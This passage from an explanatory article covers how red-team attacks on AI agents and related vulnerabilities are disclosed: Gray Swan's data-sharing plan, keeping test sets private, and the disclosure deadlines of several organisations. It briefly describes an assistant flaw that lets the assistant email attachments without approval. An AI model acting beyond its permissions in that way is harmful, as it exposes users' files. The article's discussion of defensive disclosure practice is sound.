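Withholding attack text makes it harder for deployers to run their own tests. Dziemian reports that under Gray Swan's disclosure plan, the UK and US government testers receive all of the competition's data, while each AI company receives the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The public gets the scenarios, the judging system and a small sample that includes 95 attacks. Gray Swan chose those 95 because they had broken one open model and had not worked on any of the closed ones, so replaying them would provide almost no evidence about an agent that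 runs on one of those closed models.

Another reason to withhold attacks is that developers may train their models on a public test, deliberately or not, and a good score then shows little about how the models handle new attacks. ISED Canada suggests that impartial outside organisations keep part of each test set private. A deployer could ask such an organisation to run the private attacks on the deployer's own configuration and report only the results.

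#### How long to wait

Researchers also disagree about how long to give developers to repair a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, because complex flaws may take longer to repair. Anthropic, by contrast, is shortening its deadlines. From January 2027, it will give other companies 30 days to repair serious flaws that its models find, down from 90, and 45 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details. These deadlines generally don't cover flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own products.

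Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will also reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028. Both organisations argue that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warns that the extra pressure could make software maintainers burn out and give up.

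Deployers may be able to act before a repair exists. If the developer had known on the first day that the assistant could send attachments without approval, customers could have blocked it that afternoon from emailing files. Warning thousands of customers will probably also alert some attackers, so an early warning makes sense when a setting can stop the attack. If no setting can, the developer should switch off the vulnerable feature or finish the repair before sending the details.
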